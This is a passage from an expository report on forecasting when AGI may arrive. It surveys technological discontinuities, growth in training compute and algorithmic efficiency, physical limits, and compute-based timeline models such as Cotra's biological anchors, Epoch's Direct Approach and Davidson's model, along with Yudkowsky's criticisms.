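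The group collected 21 case studies covering 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. It found ten events that each put some trend more than a century ahead and clearly broke with the earlier pattern:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first and second working telegraph cables across the Atlantic
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
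- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missiles
- a superconductor discovered in 1987 that works at unusually high temperatures

Nuclear weapons made the largest of these jumps, about 7,000 years' progress in energy released per unit of weight.

At least one such jump occurred in 32% of the trends, but that overstates how common they are, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, including ones that other people suggested. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate check of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have made a big jump. Its author guessed that closer study would confirm a third of those, or 4 of the 50 (8%).

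Even the higher figure is the chance of a jump at some point in the whole period studied, often a century or more. In any one year, a trend had only about a 0.1% chance of a large, clear jump. Progress was smooth in the two AI cases the group examined. Chess program ratings showed no jump of even ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition accuracy when the neural network AlexNet won the main contest in 2012.

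The first nonstop transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden result. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further every year since 1903, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When two pilots managed it in 1919, their plane averaged about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. Grace points out that someone tracking the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles. AI might follow the same pattern if a system has to reach some level of reliability before it can do a whole job unaided. Its test scores could rise smoothly for years while its usefulness for that job stayed close to zero and then jumped.

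Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees AI jump ahead of its trend should expect faster progress afterwards rather than a pause while the old trend catches up.

### How well cost trends hold

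Most technologies improve without such jumps, and some improve regularly enough to forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on the costs of 53 technologies. They extended each trend from various points in the past, using only the data available by then, and compared the results with what later happened.

Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, which is the trend, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year shifts every later cost as well. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend from a short record, often of only 15 or 20 years. In the simplest version, with m yearly changes to learn from and yearly shocks of typical size K, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is

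K × √(τ + τ²/m)

For a technology with 15 yearly changes on record and shocks of about 10%, the typical error in forecasting next year's cost is about 10%. For the cost fifteen years ahead, the formula gives an error of 0.55 on the logarithmic scale, so the forecast could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 1.7. Farmer and Lafond found that the real errors were larger than this simple version predicts, because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. Once they corrected for that, the formula described the errors well across many technologies. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless.

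Cost trends varied enormously between technologies. After inflation, solar panels cost about 2,330 times less per watt in 2013 than in 1956. Over roughly the same period, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three. The cost of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. The paper estimated only about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as they had in 2013. For several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

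For AI timelines, these results justify extending a well-measured trend, such as the falling price of compute, as long as the forecaster widens the range for later years. They don't show how cheap compute must become before someone can build AGI. Farmer and Lafond could test their forecasts because solar panels already existed and had a price.

### How far a prior can take a forecast

A prior gives a forecaster a starting point and makes extreme confidence harder to defend. Even with pessimistic values for every input, Davidson estimated about a 1% chance of AGI by 2036. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand therefore needs a specific reason to think AGI is out of reach, and can't just point to seventy years of failure. Being 95% sure AGI will arrive by 2036 requires strong evidence from AI itself, because no reasonable way of counting past attempts gives a probability close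 to that.

Reasonable starting points still differ a lot. For the ten years to 2036, Laplace's rule gives 12%, while Davidson's 1/300, with years as trials, now gives 2.6%. To get from 12% to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is about seven times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't; from 2.6%, the evidence must be about 37 times as likely. Two people could therefore agree completely about what today's systems show and still disagree about whether AGI is more likely than not by 2036.

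A forecaster also can't estimate from history alone how close AI systems are to AGI. Laplace's rule and Davidson's method use only the time and effort people have put in and the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet. Both would give the same estimate today if AI systems had not improved since 2021, provided that companies had hired as many researchers and used as much compute.

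## How fast the compute used to train AI has grown

AI models have improved so regularly as training runs have grown that many forecasters treat compute as the main driver of progress. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) attributes about two-thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models to scale. Outsiders can also estimate compute more easily than the quality of a company's research, because compute depends on the number of chips used, their speed and how long they ran.

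### Estimating the compute behind one model

The most reliable estimates start from the training recipe. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and developers train it to predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, so

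training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The total was therefore about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

If the developer hasn't published the recipe, researchers can work from the hardware instead:

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. It is usually 30–50% in large training runs because the chips are idle some of the time, until data reaches them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days. Each chip had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, so at an assumed utilization of 30%, the training used about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

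For some closed models, researchers know neither the training recipe nor the hardware. They can estimate the compute by comparing these models' benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. Researchers can't use these estimates to test whether more compute raises scores, because they assumed that it does when they made them.

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for its estimates of training compute. The most precise estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, and the most speculative to within a factor of 31. GPT-4's estimate is among the speculative ones because it relies on secondhand reports. An error of a factor of 31 equals about two years of growth at the current rate. It would badly distort a claim about GPT-4 alone, but would have much less effect on a trend fitted to many models across several orders of magnitude.

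### From single models to a trend

Researchers estimate the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitting a straight line. The slope depends on which models they include. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest when it came out. Compute for those models grew 5.3× a year between 2010 and May 2024, but growth slowed to about 4.2× a year around 2018. The 4.2× figure excludes two versions of the Go-playing system AlphaGo, which used enormous amounts of compute to simulate games. Including them lowers it to 3.3×.

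Training compute for language models as a whole grew much faster, by 9.5× a year from 2017 to 2024, because they started small and caught up with the largest systems in other fields around mid-2020. After that, growth for the largest language models slowed to about 5× a year.

The same analysis checked the trend against later models. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, growth of 4–5× a year predicts a largest model of 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. The estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls within that range. But the growth rate came partly from models released after GPT-3, so the match is not an independent test of the trend. Someone with only the earlier data would have found rates from 3.2× to 6.9× a year, depending on the models chosen, and forecasts for Gemini Ultra based on those rates would have differed by up to a factor of 15.

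Epoch AI still estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. That rate is well supported up to early 2025 but mostly an extrapolation since then, because public data have been thin. In September 2026, the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, which xAI released in July 2025. If the trend had continued, the largest run by the end of 2026 would be about ten times bigger. Such a run may well exist, but the leading companies no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell.

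### What the growth consists of

A training run can use more compute because it has more chips, because it lasts longer, or because each chip is faster. Epoch AI estimated each part separately for frontier models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, but measured compute for the same group of models grew 4.2× a year. The results differ because Epoch fitted each rate to a different subset of models, as it knows the number of chips for some and the running time for others. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year, close to the direct measurement.

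The growth in training compute can also be split into higher spending and more computing performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5× a year and performance per dollar rises 1.49× a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2×, close to the measured 5×. This match isn't independent confirmation, because researchers estimate costs largely from the same chip counts and running times they use to estimate compute. The two rates also cover different periods. The figure for performance per dollar starts in 2023, and most of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

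On this split, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in compute. If training budgets stopped rising, compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months, so a forecast depends more on when companies stop raising budgets than on any likely change in chip design.

### Chip supply and company totals

The compute used in a single training run has been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. If the largest run grows 5× a year and supply grows 2.5×, the largest run's share of the world's yearly AI computing doubles every year, so a share of 1% would exceed 100% after seven years. Training compute therefore can't keep growing at its current rate indefinitely unless chip production grows faster.

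A company's total compute covers experiments and serving customers as well as training. OpenAI's total grew around 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The leading companies use a minority of the world's AI chips, so they can still outgrow the market for a while by taking a larger share. A company can also enlarge one training run by moving chips from other work, or spend heavily on chips without starting a record run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which covers much more than training, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

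### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Better methods also raise effective compute. If training compute grows 5× in a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15×. Efficiency gains are much harder to measure than growth in training compute.

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as a residual, the part of the improvement in AI ability that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity. They subtract what extra labor and capital explain from the growth in output, and attribute the rest to better technology. The AI residual includes the effects of better algorithms, but also those of better training data and any errors in the other measurements.

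One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of ability and track the smallest amount of compute with which anyone has reached it. Few models qualify at each level, so the results are noisy, and some fits imply gains of 30,000× a year. Another way is to fit a statistical model that relates ability to compute and date. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study behind the often-quoted figure of 3× a year, did this for 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a gain of 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

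Newer estimates are mostly higher but vary more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports a later study's estimate of about 6× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* used the first method on models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16× to 60×. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found only about 1.6× a year with the amount of data and model size held fixed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviewed estimates whose error bars ran from 1.1× to 300× and gave a personal best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

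Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho thinks most of the gain comes from better data, including text written by other AI models. An early example is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. A developer that catches up this way needs far less compute than the pioneer did, but the method helps less at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to learn from.

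Algorithmic gains may depend on compute, which is a more serious problem for forecasters. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these explained less than a 10-fold gain. Others in the published literature explained less than another 10-fold. They also compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the advantage keeps growing at that rate, it exceeds 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP.

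On this account, much of what looked like a steady series of inventions was the growing benefit of a few inventions as training runs got larger. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the older design was tested only below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the pattern is extrapolated across more than five orders of magnitude. If this account is right, forecasters can't treat progress in compute and algorithms as independent. A slowdown in compute growth would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and a model that multiplies two independent growth rates would then give dates that are too early.

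### What pretraining loss adds

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, and it reflects both compute and algorithms. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the record for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Steady growth in effective compute would normally slow the decline slightly, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

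Effective compute at OpenAI has therefore probably grown unusually fast in 2026, but the recent pace may not last. In gw's *Shortform* (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the average over the whole period, roughly twice the earlier rate, is a better guide to future growth than the sevenfold jump. The way the jump was measured may also explain part of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens from one model to the next, but doubts that the jump is an artifact.

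Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have missed most of the improvement between them.

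### Physical limits

#### Power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, required 300 megawatts. Five more doublings would bring the leading system to nearly 10 gigawatts by early 2030, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Developers can avoid drawing all the power in one place by spreading a training run across several sites. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Google and OpenAI have already done this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

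Large data centers take about two years to build, so forecasters can use construction plans to estimate some of the compute that will soon be available. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center in November 2026, Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% utilization, it could do about nine times as much computation in three months as was used to train Grok 4, so a training run that keeps up with the trend of 5× growth per year is physically possible today. Meta plans a site with more than twice that capacity by January 2028.

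#### Chip manufacture

Chip factories could become a tighter limit than electricity. In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* that AI chips took up about 15% of fabrication capacity. Fewer than three doublings would bring that share to 100%. After that, output could grow only as fast as manufacturers improved the chips or built new factories.

#### Data

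Developers usually spend extra compute partly on bigger models and partly on more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says training datasets have grown about 2.5× a year. At that rate they would be almost a hundred times larger after five years, and people don't write nearly fast enough to keep up. Text generated by AI can fill some of the gap, and reinforcement learning needs less text because models can practice on tasks instead. But reinforcement learning competes for the same chips. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested in early 2025 that they could keep expanding it at the existing pace for only one or two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

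#### The length of a run

A very long training run can be worse than a shorter one that finishes on the same day. Starting early gives more running time, but it commits the developer to older chips and methods. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate g per year. A run of d years that ends on a fixed date then achieves effective compute in proportion to

d × e^(−gd)

The best length for a training run is 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithms and chips per year. With algorithms improving 3× a year and chips 1.35×, that is 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35), or 0.71 years (about 8.6 months). Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs have been getting 1.4× longer each year and will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

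The best length for a training run depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If that rate is 10× a year, the best length is under five months, and developers may already have little reason to make their runs longer. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute slows from 5× to about 3.6× a year unless companies add chips faster.

### A trend that has changed before

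The growth rate has already changed greatly at least once. Before about 2010, according to Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months*, training compute for notable systems doubled about every 21 months. That is 1.49× a year, almost exactly what falling chip prices alone would provide. Growth became much faster when deep learning started to work well and developers found it worthwhile to spend more on each model. This faster growth depends on developers choosing to keep increasing their spending, and they could stop if the returns disappoint or the money runs out.

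Moore's law lasted for decades partly because chipmakers planned around it, and AI companies may keep the present trend going by ordering power and chips years ahead. That makes a sudden stop in the next year or two unlikely, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s. Over the four years to the end of 2030, growth of 5× a year would multiply the compute used in the largest training run by 625, growth of 3.6× by about 170, and the pre-2010 rate by only about 5. How much those differences change a timeline depends on how much compute AGI requires.

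## How compute models turn growth into a date

Compute models all turn growth in compute into a date in the same basic way. The forecaster estimates the effective compute needed to train an AI that reaches the milestone, projects the effective compute of the largest training run in each future year, and finds the year when the projection reaches the requirement.

### Finding the crossing point

Take an invented milestone that needs 10³¹ FLOP of effective compute. Suppose the largest run at the end of 2026 has 10²⁷ FLOP and effective compute grows 5× a year. The gap is a factor of 10,000, so

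years until crossing = log 10,000 ÷ log 5 ≈ 5.7

and the milestone arrives in late 2032. If the true requirement is ten times larger, the date moves by log 10 ÷ log 5, or only about 1.4 years.

The table compares this with a case in which growth drops to 1.5× a year at the end of 2031, perhaps because companies stop raising their budgets. After that, each further tenfold increase in compute takes 5.7 years.

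| Requirement | Date if growth stays at 5× | Date if growth slows after 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2031 | 2031 |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 2032 | 2034 |
| 10³² FLOP | 2034 | 2040 |
| 10³³ FLOP | 2035 | 2046 |

Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much compute AGI requires, so forecasters assign probabilities to many possible amounts. They then calculate the chance of reaching AGI by a given year by adding the probabilities of the amounts below the compute available by then. Someone who thinks the four requirements in the table are equally likely would give a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2034 if compute keeps growing fast, and 50% if growth slows.

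### From running a mind to training one

The roboticist Hans Moravec used an early version of this method in 1988. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹³ operations a second, projected when computers would catch up, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, computers reached his projected 2010 speed two years early, but human-level AI didn't follow. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar comparison in 2001 and got a date of 2023.

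Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a mind, but training a neural network takes far more compute than running it. Training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that can run it would take decades at least.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train a single model that would count as transformative AI (TAI). The report calculates the compute required in six ways, each based on a comparison with biology that Cotra calls an anchor.

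### The six anchors

Three of the anchors describe a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ operations a second, since it has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and each fires roughly once a second. She assumed that an artificial network would need ten times as many, because engineered devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The compute needed to train it is

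compute per subjective second × horizon length × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for a reader is three or four words. The horizon length is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A gambler at a slot machine sees the result within a second, but a company founder might wait ten years.

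Cotra expected the network to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and expected larger networks to need more examples. With roughly one example per parameter and a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. She thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible and called this her largest source of uncertainty, so she split the neural-network hypothesis into short, medium and long horizons.

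The table gives Cotra's weights, with the median requirements as summarised in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*. All of them assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32, scaled up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but as few parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
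| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than evolution used | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts with the computation a human brain does in a billion seconds, which is 10²⁴ operations at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because neural networks learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for instance, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Even after this adjustment, the anchor implied a good chance that companies could already have trained a transformative model for a few million dollars, or at most a billion. Cotra gave the anchor low weight mainly because no company had done so.

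The genome anchor treats the 750 million bytes of human DNA as the parameters that evolution had to find. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design anything that compact, because ordinary networks of similar power have hundreds of thousands of times as many parameters.

The evolution anchor multiplies the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²¹ animals alive at any time and 10⁴ operations per second per animal. The last figure is a guess for a nematode, a tiny worm, because most of the animals were very small. Cotra thought researchers could probably do better than evolution, which was under no pressure to limit computation.

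### From the anchors to 2052

The medium-horizon anchor shows how Cotra turned a compute requirement into a date. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the anchor's training run of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's yearly economic output. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. If the price and the requirement each halve ten times by 2045, the cost falls about a millionfold, to $300 billion.

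She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. With 3% economic growth, that limit would be a little over $400 billion in 2045, so someone could afford the run around then.

Combining all the anchors gave a median of 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and a 78% chance by 2100. The median is later than 2045 partly because 35% of the weight is on the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor, and the possibility that every anchor is too low. These dates are when the training would become affordable, so building the system could take longer. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, that the estimates were "very much in flux".

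The median is less sensitive to the anchors than their enormous range suggests. Astral Codex Ten changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in compute prices and sped up algorithmic progress. Together, these moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065. But some of the changes partly offset each other, so an individual input could still matter a lot.

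In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She now thought that AI that was good only at AI research would be enough, since it could develop more general systems. Such an AI might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. A dollar had also bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed.

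### Epoch's Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, looked for a requirement that didn't depend on the brain. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, uses scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. The one they chose has the form

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to past training runs. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, which represents the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model of human text. The excess above E therefore measures how far the model is from writing exactly as people do.

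Now imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token of human text gives an ideal judge a little evidence, equal on average to the model's excess loss. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 99% sure needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes ln 99, or about 4.6, units of evidence. The length of text required is then about

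4.6 ÷ excess loss

If a model's excess loss were 0.1, an ideal judge would need 46 tokens to tell its text from human writing. Epoch AI polled its staff on how many times more text a human judge would need and took 53 as the median estimate, so a person would need about 2,400 tokens.

The method then needs a text length at which imitation becomes transformative. Epoch AI chose scientific writing, reasoning that a model whose papers pass as an expert's could do much of the expert's work. Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for this length, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. For a human judge to need 21,000 tokens to tell the model's writing from an expert's, the excess loss must fall to about 0.012. With Epoch's central figures for the scaling law, reaching that loss takes roughly 10³² FLOP using the most compute-efficient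 mix of parameters and data.

Doubling the text length takes about 90 times as much compute. Epoch AI regarded the result as an upper bound, since there may be ways to automate science that take less compute than imitating scientists this closely. To allow for that, it moved each estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, which turns 10³² into 10³⁰.

A reader commenting on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected that E need not be related to human ability. E is the lowest loss that one type of network can reach on one set of data, and a different type of network would have a different minimum. This is a serious problem for the Direct Approach because an excess loss of 0.012 is far below that of any model used to fit the curve, so a small error in E could change the compute requirement by several orders of magnitude.

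To get a date, Epoch AI ran many simulations with different values for the requirement and the growth rates. A simulation reaches transformative AI in the first year when

algorithmic efficiency × spending × FLOP per dollar > requirement

The Direct Approach model's default settings gave a median of 2036 in August 2023, as Hadshar (2023) reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch warned that the results "should not be construed as the authors' all-things-considered views" and described them as what a well-informed extrapolation might predict. Two months later, Epoch raised its growth rates for spending and algorithms, and the median in the latest version is 2029.

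Hadshar also ran the model with the much slower growth rates that superforecasters predicted in a 2022 tournament, which moved the median from 2036 to 2065. The superforecasters' own timelines were even later.

### Davidson's model of AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's report and the Direct Approach both project progress in chips and algorithms as trends that AI doesn't affect. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model includes AI's effect on that progress. It divides cognitive work into many tasks, including those in AI research. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. Tasks that AI can't yet do limit this speedup, so it starts small and grows as fewer of them remain.

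Suppose the largest run is a hundredfold short of the requirement, while compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×. Together they grow 15× a year, which closes the gap in 1.7 years. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency grows 9× a year and the gap closes in 1.2 years. Davidson's model also allows for faster progress in chips and higher investment.

According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's version moved the median ten years earlier, to 2043. A 2025 review by John Crox found a larger problem in both models, which assumed effective compute would grow about 3.6× a year, whereas Epoch AI's data implied 10.7×. In 2020 the medium-horizon anchor was eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. Steady growth of 3.6× a year would close that gap in about 20 years, and 10.7× would close it in less than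 11. With Crox's corrections, Davidson's model gives 2030.

Algorithms accounted for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Cotra had expected them to improve about 1.3× a year, while Epoch estimated 3×. Cotra's main source was a study of six image-recognition models, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody could yet optimise for that goal directly, and said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

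Changes other than this correction can also produce an earlier date. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that none of Cotra's reasons for shortening her timeline in 2022 was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Several uncertain inputs can each move the median by years, so a version of the model that now gives 2030 may have the right date even if its inputs are wrong.

### Yudkowsky's objection

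In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that we can't use biology to work out how much compute AGI requires. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI by asking when computers will be able to draw 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that we can't infer one's energy needs from the other's. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people find comparisons of computation plausible only because they understand the brain's computation less well than its energy use.

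Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example of a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and forecasts spaceflight for the year when ships will be as big as the Moon.

Compute is a better measure than watts or the size of ships, because neural networks have become more capable as developers trained them with more compute. That supports using compute to track progress, but it doesn't show that the brain's compute marks the point where AGI becomes possible. Yudkowsky seems right about this, because the anchors' medians span thirteen orders of magnitude and nothing in biology shows which one engineers should use.

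One reply treats the brain as an upper bound on the compute AI will need. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that if evolution found the best algorithm, engineers who also find it will match the brain with the same compute, and if evolution found a worse one, they will need less. This argument holds only if engineers find algorithms at least as good as evolution's. It also leaves open whether the bound is the compute used in a lifetime of learning or in the whole of evolution.

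Yudkowsky's second argument is that AI advances through new methods, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress can't represent. He calculated that Cotra's rate implied a roughly fiftyfold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2006. If so, researchers using 2006 methods could have matched the best systems of 2021 with fifty times as much compute, which he considered absurd.

The AI researcher Mark Xu replied that each method benefits from extra compute only up to a point. In the range where an old method still works, a new one may save only a modest amount of compute, and its main advantage is that it keeps improving beyond that range. The comparison of transformers and LSTMs described earlier fits this account because the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

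Chess shows the same pattern. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on the report, found that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Cheaper hardware since 1995 had cut the cost of winning well over a thousandfold. But no realistic amount of hardware would have made the old programs as good as those of 2015.

Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore depend on whether they measure the compute needed to reproduce an old result or what new methods make possible. Astral Codex Ten similarly explains that Cotra's figure was low because it was based on the falling compute needed for an image-recognition result that was already easy by 2019. Yudkowsky's calculation had pointed to a problem with this figure, which later proved to be the least accurate input in Cotra's model.

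The retrospective finds no new paradigm so far of the kind Yudkowsky expected to upset the calculation. Improvement has stayed regular enough to measure in effective compute. Yudkowsky also predicted that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's median, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, someone would probably find a better one first. Most forecasts have since moved earlier, but mainly because existing methods improved faster than Cotra assumed.

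His third argument was that forecasters always put AGI about thirty years away, and Cotra's median was 32 years after the report. This is a reason to suspect that authors adjust their inputs until the date seems respectable, but it doesn't identify an error in the model. The pattern is also weaker than it looks, because the line Matthew Barnett fitted to past predictions matched the thirty-year rule poorly unless he left out every date after 2100.

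Recent training runs provide a limited test of the anchors. If algorithms have improved 3× a year since 2020, Grok 4's 2025 training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, but no new industrial revolution has followed. If algorithms have improved 10× a year, the run was equivalent to about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, close to the short-horizon anchor. Because the rate of improvement is uncertain, forecasters can't say with confidence which anchors AI has already passed.

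### What current models keep

Forecasters still compare an estimated compute requirement with the effective compute available, and many now include Davidson's feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. This approach has lasted partly because it assumes little. One comment on *Draft report on AI timelines* notes that someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use Cotra's model by raising the compute requirement and lowering it over time as data collection improves.

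These calculations largely no longer rely on the brain. The AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder from the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR. Forecasters can correct that estimate every few months using new test results, which they could never do with measurements of the brain. But they still have to judge how long a task an AI must complete to count as an Automated Coder.

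## Trends in what AI systems can do

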